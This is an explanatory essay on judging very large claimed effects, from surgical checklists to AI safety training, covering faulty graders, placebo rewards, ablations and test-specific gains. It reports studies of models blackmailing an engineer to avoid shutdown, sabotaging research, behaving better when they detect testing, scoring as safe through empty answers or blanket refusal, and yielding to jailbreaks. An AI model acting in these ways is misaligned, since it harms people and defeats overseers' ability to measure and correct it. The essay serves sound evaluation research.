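*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) was the first major study of the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, a list of 19 items that staff read aloud. It also compared results before and after, at eight hospitals in eight countries. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and complications from 11% to 7%. Neither change is close to fivefold, but nearly halving deaths is remarkable for such a simple intervention.

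In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths, eight hospitals (2009) | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Deaths, Ontario (2014) | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications, eight hospitals (2009) | 11.0% | 7.0% |
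| Complications, Ontario (2014) | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The odds ratio for death was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. Ontario's checklists may therefore have cut deaths by up to a fifth, but they almost certainly didn't halve them.

The Ontario study had no separate control group either, so it doesn't prove that the first result was an artefact. The first eight hospitals were taking part in a research project, and they included several in poorer countries, which had more room for improvement. Hospitals in Ontario introduced checklists when the province was about to require public reporting of checklist use, and a team can tick every box without changing how it works.

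Schiff and Shojania (2021), in *Looking back on the history of patient safety*, note Leape's admission that the checklist fell short when its advocates took it to less committed hospitals. They conclude that evidence of large and lasting benefits is still limited for both the surgical checklist and the central line programme.

Better evidence was possible. Chen and colleagues cite a controlled study of team training for operating room staff. It found a significant reduction in deaths even though deaths in the control group were falling by 7% a year.

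### What makes an uncontrolled result more convincing

An abrupt change is harder to attribute to a trend than a gradual one, especially if similar outcomes don't change at the same time. *Impact of intensified prevention measures on rates of hospital-acquired bloodstream infection* (2023) followed Israeli intensive care units through three phases of catheter precautions and also counted bloodstream infections unrelated to catheters. The rates below come from its yearly counts.

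| | 2012 | 2013 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catheter infections per 1,000 catheter-days | 7.4 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Other bloodstream infections per 1,000 patient-days | 5.4 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.1 |

From 2012 to 2019, catheter infections fell 3.7-fold and other infections 1.8-fold. If the fall in other infections reflects the background trend, the precautions account for only about a twofold reduction. They may account for more, because better hygiene could also have prevented some of the other infections.

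The timing of the fall in catheter infections is more persuasive than its total size. Catheter infections dropped by about 40% between 2012 and 2013 and by a similar proportion between 2017 and 2018, while other infections hardly changed. Between 2013 and 2017, other infections fell faster than catheter infections, so the decline in those years could easily be a background trend. The researchers' model estimated smaller drops of 37% and 22%, and the second was not statistically significant.

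Staggering a programme's introduction across groups of sites makes a coincidence less likely, because an effective programme should lower the rate in each group soon after that group joins. Researchers still have to adjust for changes over time. *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* (2017) describes one such trial, in which the intervention seemed slightly beneficial until researchers adjusted for an improvement already under way at sites that had not started. The adjusted estimate suggested harm but was not statistically significant.

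A long series of measurements from before an intervention can reveal an existing trend, even when every site starts the intervention at once. Chen and colleagues describe a Boston hospital where patients went home sooner after it introduced standard care plans for three operations. But data from the two previous years suggested that stays were already getting shorter, both there and at neighbouring hospitals.

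In *Abstracts from the 5th International Conference on Prevention & Infection Control* (2019), van der Kooi and colleagues report that the rate of catheter-related infections in a Dutch programme was 61% lower in 2010 than in 2009. But 2009 was the programme's first year, and only nine hospitals supplied data for that year. The evaluation used no earlier data, although hospitals had been able to monitor these infections through a national surveillance scheme since 2002. The figures for 2009 and 2010 alone can't show whether infections were already falling or whether 2009 was an unusually bad year.

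Knowing how an intervention works also helps, particularly if it makes the harm physically impossible. If concentrated potassium chloride is removed from a ward, nurses there can't inject it by accident. Chlorhexidine is also well understood to kill bacteria on the skin, but a programme that recommends it prevents infections only if staff start using it where they didn't before.

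## Faulty measurement and faulty baselines

A good control group protects against trends and confounders, but not against a fault in how researchers measure or record the outcome. A large effect is also weaker evidence against such a fault than against a confounder. A confounder must change the risk at least tenfold to produce a tenfold difference, and few things do, whereas a fault only has to change the record. If the program that grades a retrained AI model crashes and marks every answer harmless, the misalignment rate falls to zero, whatever the model did.

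Many measurement faults make an effect look smaller. Suppose the true misalignment rate falls from 20% to 1%, and the grader wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers from both models. The recorded rates will be 24% and about 6%, so a twentyfold reduction will look fourfold. If the grader instead misses half of the harmful answers from both models, the recorded rates will be 10% and 0.5%, and the ratio won't change. Apart from chance, a grading fault exaggerates the ratio only if it affects the two models differently.

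The baseline may be too high. Suppose training halves the true rate of harmful answers, from 5% to 2.5%. The untrained model discusses dangerous subjects at length, and the grader wrongly flags 20% of its harmless answers. The trained model gives short refusals, which the grader never flags. The recorded rate then falls from 24% to 2.5%, nearly a tenfold reduction.

### Twyman's law

Analysts of online experiments have a rule for such results called Twyman's law. Kohavi (2023), in *When Not to Trust a Published A/B Test*, words it as "Any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong". He often cited it when colleagues at Microsoft and Airbnb presented extreme results, and he estimates that they found an invalidating problem about nine times in ten.

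That figure is from memory and covers only the results he chose to challenge. It also comes from a field where very large effects are very rare. Still, Kohavi says that the most extreme of the surprising results he uses in his teaching replicated several times.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which funds Wikipedia, once compared square and rounded corners on its box asking for donations. Kohavi and colleagues recount that the estimated effect was −15%. The staff thought this was implausibly large and consulted an outside statistician, who noticed that the groups were unbalanced. The treatment group should have supplied half of the data throughout the test, but because of a bug in the assignment or recording, its share fluctuated between 50% and 100%.

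A test can show an effect where there is none if the share of visitors who see each version changes over time and the outcome does too. Suppose 100,000 people visit on each of two days, and 2% donate on the first day and 1% on the second, whichever donation box they see. If the software shows the new box to 50% of visitors on the first day and 90% on the second, the new box will collect 1,900 donations from 140,000 people (1.36%) and the old one 1,100 from 60,000 (1.83%). The new box will appear to cut the donation rate by 26%.

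Experimenters can detect this fault by counting the people in each group. If x of n people land in a group that should receive half of them, then

z = (x − n/2)/(√n/2)

and chance alone rarely takes z beyond 3 in either direction. Kohavi and colleagues applied this check to an advertising study by the researchers who had reported the 55% lift from rounded buttons. One version of the advertisement had appeared 83,331 times and the other 65,495 times, which gives a z of 46. The advertising system had not assigned people at random.

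### The chance that a very large effect is real

Twyman's law follows from Bayes' theorem if faults are more common than real effects of the same size. The figures here are only illustrative. Suppose that 1 in 200 interventions has a true tenfold effect, and that in 1 in 50 a fault produces the appearance of one. Out of 10,000 interventions, 50 will show a real tenfold effect and 200 a false one:

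P(real) = 50/(50 + 200) = 20%

Now suppose researchers apply a check that catches 90% of the faults and never rejects a real effect. Only 20 false results remain:

P(real) = 50/(50 + 20) ≈ 71%

The next table extends the example to other effect sizes, assuming that larger real effects are rarer and that faults produce false effects of every size equally often.

| Apparent effect | Real, per 10,000 | Faults, per 10,000 | Chance it is real | After the check |
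| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twofold | 1,000 | 200 | 83% | 98% |
| Tenfold | 50 | 200 | 20% | 71% |
| Hundredfold | 2 | 200 | 1% | 9% |

Under these assumptions, a larger effect is less likely to be real. The assumptions don't hold for parachutes or the removal of a lodged bead, which have real effects far above tenfold and outcomes that nobody is likely to misjudge. In much of AI safety, real effects are smaller and outcomes are easier to misjudge. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that changing a model's instructions typically reduced unsafe behaviour by only 5–10% across four benchmarks. A tenfold reduction from a new instruction would therefore be surprising, and a faulty measurement or baseline would be a likely explanation.

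Repeating the measurement with the same faulty instrument doesn't help, and consistent results can even be a bad sign. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, imagine a Roman pot that is equally likely to come from Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for British clay gives the right answer 70% of the time. But 1% of pots, half of them British, contain an additive that makes the test positive 90% of the time wherever the pot came from. After n positive results in a row, the probability that the pot is British is

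P = [0.495 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.005 × 0.9ⁿ] / [0.495 × (0.7ⁿ + 0.3ⁿ) + 0.01 × 0.9ⁿ]

This probability peaks at about 95% after five positive results, then falls to 90% after ten and 62% after twenty. An ordinary British pot would almost certainly have produced some negative results by then, so the additive becomes the more likely explanation. In a similar model of police identity parades, Gunn and colleagues find that if 1% of parades are biased against the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95% certainty.

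Confidence declines only if the fault makes the test useless. Gunn and colleagues note that if the test still works a little on contaminated pots, enough results will eventually restore confidence. More results from a grader that marks everything safe would not, because they carry no information about safety.

### Random rewards as a placebo

Medical researchers give some patients a placebo to measure how much they would improve without the active ingredient. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran a similar test of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, replacing the usual reward for correct answers with several worse ones, including one decided by a coin flip. Before this training, the model solved 49.4%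 of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model most often gave before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin flip) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Without the run that used random rewards, a researcher might have credited correct feedback with the whole 29.1-point gain, rather than the 7.7 points by which it beat random rewards. Random rewards generally failed to help models from the Llama and OLMo families, so a team that tested a new training method only on Qwen could easily have mistaken a peculiarity of Qwen for a success of the method.

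One explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems had leaked into the model's original training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer test, Qwen completed none of the problems. Wu and colleagues also generated new arithmetic problems, on which training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen but training with random rewards did not.

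Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, traced the recall of memorised answers to a few of the model's middle layers. They could raise or lower its performance on the leaked problems by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in those layers. The original experiments also fit the memorisation explanation. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, which were written after the models' training data had been collected, rewards other than the correct one changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

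Shao and colleagues favoured another explanation, that training had amplified a useful habit. Qwen often writes Python code as it reasons, although it cannot run the code. Its accuracy was 60.9% on answers with code and 28.0% on answers without, and training with false rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. Shao and colleagues attributed this increase to clipping, which limits how far one training step can change the probability of each piece of text. The limit is proportional to the current probability, so a habit that is already common can gain more than a rare one.

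The habit can't easily account for the whole gain, which was 21.4 points. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, raising the share with code from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 points, and raising it to 100% about 11.5. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also calculated that clipping gives too weak a signal to explain the improvement. They found similar gains in some Llama models, which counts against contamination of Qwen as a complete explanation.

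A third possibility is that the models learned to format their answers as the grader expected. Rewarding them for using the answer box, whether or not the answer was correct, produced almost half of the full gain. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format made the untrained Qwen model perform much worse. Much of its apparent improvement only brought it back to the level it had reached without that format, so the baseline was too low.

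Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured the same problem in models trained with correct rewards. On one set of science questions, the gain was 30.6 points with a grader that checked only the answer box, but 9.8 points when Lyu rescored the same outputs with a program that also recognised answers in the text. Across three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, format accounted for 82% of the gain in four pairs of models. It accounted for almost none of the gain in a larger pair, or on mathematics problems like those in MATH-500, where models already boxed nearly all their answers before training.

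Leaked problems probably explain much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but random rewards can also raise accuracy when no problems have leaked. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested versions of the OLMo-2 model on synthetic arithmetic problems. With random rewards alone, one version's accuracy rose nearly sixfold, from 13.5% to 80.0%. That was the best of 16 runs, though, and the average gain in those runs was only 4.5 points.

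Mao and colleagues argue that random training can bring out an ability the model already has but rarely uses. In another experiment, they replaced the training questions with random text. Accuracy still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, but not when they removed that instruction. The placebo run is useful even though the cause is disputed, because it measures the gain that occurs without correct feedback.

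### Broken answers that count as safe

Safety tests are especially vulnerable to faults because they usually look for something that should not happen. A model that produces nothing at all does nothing harmful. Suppose a share e of a model's answers are empty or garbled and the grader counts them as safe, while the rest are harmful at the old rate p. The recorded rate is

(1 − e) × p

so the apparent reduction is 1/(1 − e). If 80% of the answers are broken, the reduction looks fivefold, and if 95% are broken, it looks twentyfold.

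Some published grading rules count errors or very short answers as refusals. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts technical errors and requests blocked by the model's provider this way. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) uses two graders, one of which treats any answer under 50 characters as a refusal, but the paper acknowledges that this grader is defective and reports it only for comparison. Such rules may do little harm when errors are rare, as in *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), where only three empty answers counted as safe. The danger arises when an intervention makes errors or empty answers common in one group.

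In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined a test of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) acting as airline customer service. Some tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that could not be changed, and the agent passed if it left the booking alone. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of all the tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Seven of the ten agent benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed had faulty methods for judging outcomes.

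Training can also push a model towards answers that its grader wrongly accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of automatic graders, including one in which AI judges approved a single colon as an answer. In another, researchers trained models against a judge on mathematics problems, and half of the ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. A grader can therefore look accurate on the original model but fail on the trained one, which would exaggerate the measured effect.

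The error can also go in the other direction. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared AI judges with human labels on 6,442 answers to attempted attacks. The judges did little better than chance on average and substantially overstated how often attacks succeeded. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) warns that judges may score garbled text as unsafe, so it uses simple automatic rules to exclude broken answers, such as those that have fewer than 15 characters or repeat one word five times in a row. It reports the share of answers that pass alongside every result, which shows how often the intervention left the model unable to give a coherent answer.

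### Safety through damage or refusal

An accurate grader doesn't solve the problem if the intervention has made the model unable or unwilling to do anything. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) tested several forms of steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it runs. When the researchers used one existing method as a defence, accuracy on an ordinary benchmark fell from 60% to zero. They warn that steering can damage a model without changing its safety score.

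*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports that 24 of the 40 agent benchmarks it classified measure only safety. In *BARC-Bench* (2026), an agent can pass either by completing a task safely or by deferring to the user. The designers were open about this choice, which they made because they wanted to know how often agents cause harm. But a company can't tell from this score whether its new training has produced a careful agent or one that defers every time.

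*OSGuard* (2026) shows why it helps to count completed tasks separately. A guardrail, which checks an agent's actions before they take effect, reduced unsafe runs from 17 of 45 (37.8%) to 15 of 45 (33.3%). It turned one of those two runs into a safe success and stopped the other. It also stopped a run that had succeeded safely without it, so the number of safe successes did not change.

Other tests explicitly account for inactivity. *NetInjectBench* (2026) counts how often a defence blocks an action that was both safe and useful. *CounterSteer* (2026) rejects any defence that achieves a zero attack success rate by "refusing to act". Agents using its proposed defence failed to act at most 0.75 times as often as undefended agents that were not under attack.

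Inability is harder to recognise than refusal, because an agent that tries a risky task and fails may also cause no harm. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) therefore gives agents a "capability twin" of a risky task. The twin adds whatever the original lacked, such as permission, to make the task legitimate. If the agent can't complete the twin, it may have caused no harm on the risky version only because the task was too difficult.

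### Genuine effects and cheap checks

Large improvements in AI safety can pass these checks. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a defence against one kind of jailbreak for the model Falcon-Mamba. Human raters judged all 20 answers from the undefended model harmful and none of the 18 from the defended one. With so few answers, the true rate of harmful answers with the defence could still be about 15%, but even that would be a more than sixfold reduction. The raters also checked the automatic judge on 97 answers from the wider study. Its labels matched theirs on 95% of them, and it never labelled a harmful answer safe.

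The same comparison exposed a faulty baseline for another model in the study. The automatic judge had scored 32.3% of that model's answers in a control condition as harmful, but the human raters scored only 5.9% as harmful. This error had made the difference between the control and the intervention look too small.

A large effect can also appear when checks find no damage to the model. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tested steering models during fine-tuning to keep them from learning to make things up. Attack success fell sharply in all three models without an accompanying loss of accuracy or coherence.

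Many of the checks take little work. *MultiVerse* (2026), another agent benchmark, ran an agent that did nothing and confirmed that it passed none of 397 tasks. Lyu rescored stored outputs without retraining any models. The blog post *Do a sanity check on your experiments* recommends spending an hour or two reading samples of the data, the outputs and the grades. Its author helped reproduce experiments from five papers and found errors in all of them, many of which showed up as odd-looking results. Those errors did not necessarily overturn the papers' conclusions.

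Reading a random sample of answers is a particularly good way to find measurement faults when the apparent effect is very large, because the fault must then affect many answers. If broken answers created a fivefold reduction, at least 80% of answers must be broken, and five picked at random would all be intact only about once in 3,000 tries. If the true rate of harmful answers is still 20% but the grader reports 1% because it misses most of them, a careful reader of 20 random answers marked safe would have about a 98% chance of finding a harmful one. Rare harms require more reading. If the true rate is 1% and the grader misses nearly all of the harmful answers, the reader would need about 300 answers for a 95% chance of finding one.

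## Which part of an intervention did the work

A sound measurement and a control run can show that an intervention caused a very large reduction, but the size of the reduction doesn't show which component was responsible. A developer may not need to know, unless they want to use the method on a new model or drop a costly step. It also matters which component was responsible if anyone takes the result as evidence for a theory of why the method works.

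### The difficult-advice data

Kutasov and colleagues wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from taking harmful actions in honeypot scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Their most efficient training data consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. In the tests, the model faces the dilemma itself and can act on it. Despite this difference, training on 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations cut the average misalignment rate from 22% to about 1%.

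The researchers produced the data in six steps, using Claude to write and revise the text:

1. Divide Claude's constitution, a document that describes how it should behave, into sections.
2. Invent scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Draft the user's prompt.
4. Review and rewrite the prompt.
5. Draft a response, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Review the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the response.

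They then trained models on versions of the data made without step 4 or step 6.

| Training data | Misalignment rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| Without step 6 (rewriting responses) | 19% |
| Without step 4 (rewriting prompts) | 2% |
| All six steps | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that rewriting the responses accounts for a nineteenfold reduction. The other five steps achieved very little without it. That figure is imprecise. If the true rate with all six steps were 2%, the reduction would be less than tenfold. The difference between 1% and 2% was within the error bars, so rewriting the prompts may halve the rate or do nothing.

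How much a step matters can also depend on the rest of the pipeline. When the researchers trained on scenarios resembling the test, adding an instruction like the one in step 5 lowered the rate from 15% to about 3%. Training on the difficult-advice data made without step 6 gave a rate of 19%, even though that data also used such an instruction.

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the difficult-advice data works because it teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. The ablation fits that explanation but doesn't establish it, because step 6 combines a second draft with a fresh look at the constitution. Asking Claude to rewrite the responses without showing it the constitution would help separate their effects.

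### When removing one part at a time misleads

Suppose a developer combines two training components, A and B, and the misalignment rate falls from 20% to 1%. The table shows three ways this could happen.

| | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either part is enough | 20% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Each part works independently | 20% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 1% |
| The parts work only together | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1% |

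Removing an intervention's two parts one at a time makes both look useless if either is enough on its own, and a developer who then drops both will see the rate return to 20%. If the parts work only together, the same test makes each look responsible for the whole effect.

Multiplying the effects of removing each part does not always give the true effect of the package. If the package has a 20-fold effect, the product is 1 when either part alone is enough, 20 when the parts work independently, and 400 when they work only together. A product below the package's effect means that the parts overlap, and a product above it means that they depend on each other.

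Krishnamachari describes another design, in which researchers start from the baseline and add components one at a time. The effect credited to each component then depends on the order. With two components, the first one added gets all the credit if either is enough alone, and the second gets it all if they work only together.

When an intervention has two components, testing the full version, an untrained baseline and versions with each component removed covers every combination. With more components, the same approach leaves some combinations untested. *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026), a study of software that maps land use from images, shows the difficulty. The full model scored 0.0925 higher than a basic network, but the losses from removing its four components one at a time added up to only 0.0284. The paper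 attributes the shortfall to overlap between the components. That is plausible, but the researchers never trained a model with all four removed, so some other difference from the basic network could also explain it.

Whether components overlap can depend on how researchers express the effect. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, measures the interaction between two components as

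interaction = M₁₁ − M₁₀ − M₀₁ + M₀₀

where M is the score and the two subscripts show whether each component is present (1) or absent (0). The result applies only to the chosen scale. *Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) provides a real example from safety training. The method teaches a model that handles images and text to check and revise its answers, first through supervised fine-tuning on worked examples and then through reinforcement learning. Across three kinds of jailbreak, the average shares of unsafe answers were as follows.

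| Training | Unsafe answers |
| --- | --- |
| Neither stage | 56.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 18.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 9.8% |
| Both stages | 1.1% |

Alone, the stages remove 37.7 and 46.3 percentage points, which add up to far more than the 55 points they remove together, so by this measure they overlap. They reinforce each other when the reductions are measured as ratios, because the separate reductions of about 3-fold and 5.7-fold would multiply to 17-fold, but the actual reduction was about 51-fold. The paper calls both stages "indispensable", which is fair if the goal is a rate of 1%, but one stage is enough if the goal is 10%.

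### Matched placebos

Removing a set of training examples also reduces the amount of training. A matched placebo avoids this by replacing the examples with the same amount of material in the same format, but without the feature thought to produce the effect. The coin-flip rewards described earlier served a similar purpose in reinforcement learning.

A placebo run is useful because almost any further training can change a model's safety. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites earlier studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safety training. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned models on examples that were all appropriate in their own context, then tested the models in contexts where the same behaviour would be wrong. On gender equality, misalignment rates rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. If irrelevant training raises the misalignment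 rate, comparing a safety method only with the original model will understate the effect of the method's active ingredient.

Kutasov and colleagues' experiment with fictional stories had no such placebo, so it can't separate the effect of well-behaved AI characters from the effect of reading more fiction. In a later experiment, they added stories that emphasised good mental health, and misalignment fell by a factor of 1.3 to 3. They acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

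*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared two kinds of corrective training on a version of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. After 35 steps of training on secure code, 0.1% of the model's answers were misaligned. After 35 steps on correct health advice, 0.5% were, so the corrective data didn't have to be about code to reduce misalignment. But the model retrained on secure code ended up less likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on health advice.

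In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026), researchers trained robots to hold still instead of carrying out a prohibited task. The method combined examples of holding still with further practice on permitted tasks. With the practice alone, which acted as a placebo, robots reached the prohibited target in 99.7% and 100% of attempts in two sets of tasks. The full method cut these rates to 3.4% and 0.3%. Training only on the examples of holding still also kept the rates low, but the robots then failed every permitted task. A researcher who counted only prohibited actions might have missed this failure and dropped the practice.

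Researchers should check that a placebo is inactive. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), nearly every harmful dataset had a control with the same prompts, subject and format but different answers. Training on the controls usually caused little misalignment, but one model trained on secure code scored 0.275 on the study's measure of emergent misalignment. No other control exceeded 0.090.

### Two explanations that further tests changed

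Inoculation prompting is a way to train a model on data that contains a bad habit without the model generalising that habit. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training examples and left it out during testing. Models trained this way on insecure code showed much less emergent misalignment. The researchers propose that the instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the model's general character.

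A closely matched placebo supported this. Another effective instruction told the model that its code often contained a subtle error. When Tan and colleagues kept most of the wording but removed the mention of the error, the instruction no longer worked. In a separate study, Anthropic found that irrelevant changes to the training prompt had a much smaller effect.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, then replicated and extended seven experimental setups, adding irrelevant prompts such as a fact about the rotation of Venus. In five of the seven, irrelevant prompts also suppressed some of the traits the models were learning. The model seems to tie what it learns to the prompt present during training, and to show less of it when that prompt is missing. This accounts for part of the benefit, but Riché and Warncke couldn't determine how much,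 and they tested each condition with only one seed. They still think inoculation itself produces most of the benefit when the method succeeds.

How far anyone can rely on the result depends partly on why the intervention worked. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), inoculated models gave misaligned answers 2% of the time, compared with 11% for models trained without inoculation. The inoculated models' rate rose to 13% with some other test prompts, so the reduction depended on how the prompt was worded.

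*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* suggests that this dependence isn't the whole explanation. Inoculation cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models, a larger drop than placebo prompts produced, and some of the protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present during testing. Two of the three models had earlier been trained on data chosen to encourage good behaviour. Without inoculation, their misalignment rates were about the same as the third model's, so the earlier training contributed little to this result.

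The second explanation concerns reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. It seems natural that long, careful reasoning about safety would make them safer. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* by fine-tuning models on safe responses with different amounts of reasoning. The table gives the average attack success rates for two of their four models.

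| Training data | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-14B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No safety training | 63.3% | 60.0% |
| Long reasoning, improved version | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Short reasoning | 7.3% | 12.7% |
| Reasoning from a fixed template | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| A fixed refusal without reasoning | 63.3% | 1.3% |

Long reasoning was unnecessary in both models. Removing all reasoning from the safety data erased the benefit in the smaller model but gave the lowest attack success rate in the larger one, Qwen3-14B. Zhang and colleagues conclude that some reasoning is essential for safe decisions, but the safety results for Qwen3-14B don't support this. Reasoning was still worth keeping in that model's safety data, because without it the model's score on a programming test fell from 63.9% to 25.9%.

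They also investigated why safe responses copied from a stronger model had produced little improvement. They suspected "weak vacillation", in which the model's reasoning rejects a harmful request but hesitates over the request's framing, such as a role the user asks it to play. Removing examples with other risky patterns didn't help. When they also removed examples with weak vacillation, the attack success rate fell from 45% to 21%. Each dataset had 250 examples, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. But they didn't test removing only the examples with weak vacillation, so the improvement might depend on removing the others as well.

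### What ablations cost

Testing every combination of six components takes 64 (2⁶) training runs, or 320 with five seeds each. Removing the components one at a time takes seven runs including the full version, or 35 with five seeds each. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) used a compromise for four components, testing eight of the 16 combinations. The researchers chose the eight so that an interaction between two components couldn't be mistaken for the effect of a single component. However, you can't always tell from such a design which pair is interacting.

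Even simple ablations may need more computing power than researchers have. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of a reinforcement learning project, lists one ablation that ran out of memory partway through and another still waiting to start. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) confined its ablations to one model with 8 billion parameters because of limited computing power. Zhang and colleagues did the same with their 7-billion-parameter model when they tested details such as the amount of training data. Their results for reasoning show the risk of testing only one model, since an ablation on the smaller model would have given the wrong answer for the larger one.

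Kutasov and colleagues ran most of these experiments with supervised fine-tuning, which let them try many datasets quickly. They report similar effects from using the same prompts in reinforcement learning.

A developer who only wants a cheaper pipeline can remove all the doubtful steps at once and retrain. If the misalignment rate stays low, that model needs none of them. This takes one extra training run per seed, and it avoids the mistake of dropping two overlapping steps because removing either one alone made no difference.

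### Adopting a package without an explanation

If a package works, its steps require few resources, and the company has tested the model it plans to release, there is a good case for using the package without knowing how much each step contributes. Waiting for a complete set of ablations would allow preventable harm to continue. A hospital can adopt all five catheter practices for the same reason.

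Anthropic has used the methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, although Kutasov and colleagues say they lack complete explanations for several of their findings. The researchers warn that these gaps make it harder to predict how the methods will work in new settings. For example, they expect that newer models could draft and rewrite the prompt in one step, and possibly the response too. If a newer model's first draft is as good as Sonnet 4's rewrite, the step behind the nineteenfold reduction may no longer be needed.

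## Improvement on the test without improvement elsewhere

A developer can know which step of a training method improved a test score without knowing whether the model behaves better anywhere else. A test covers only a small part of what a model will meet in use. If training changes behaviour mainly in situations like those in the test, the score can improve enormously while the model's overall behaviour hardly changes.

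Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 22% of the situations that give it an opportunity, and 5% of those situations resemble the test. New training cuts the rate to 1% in the situations that resemble the test and does nothing in the rest. The overall rate is then

0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 22% ≈ 21%

The test shows a 22-fold reduction, but harmful actions have become only about 5% less common.

A similar gap can arise without any training on scenarios like those in the test, if the model detects that it is probably being tested and behaves better as a result. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Testing the model on different scenarios can reveal that its training was too narrow, but may not reveal evaluation awareness, because the model may detect that the new scenarios are tests too.

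### Training on scenarios like the test

Kutasov and colleagues measured Claude Sonnet 4's average misalignment rate on three honeypot evaluations, which gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first tried training the model on the same kind of situation. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way of achieving it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. They then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on only the transcripts in which the AI didn't act unethically.

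Training on about 10,000 of these transcripts lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%, even though each one showed an AI resisting a temptation much like those in the test. Many of the responses ignored the unethical option, so the researchers generated new ones with an extra instruction, such as to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instruction before training. The new responses discussed the ethics of the choice more often, and training on them worked much better.

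| Training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate on the honeypots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, ordinary responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, better-reasoned responses | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same method with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

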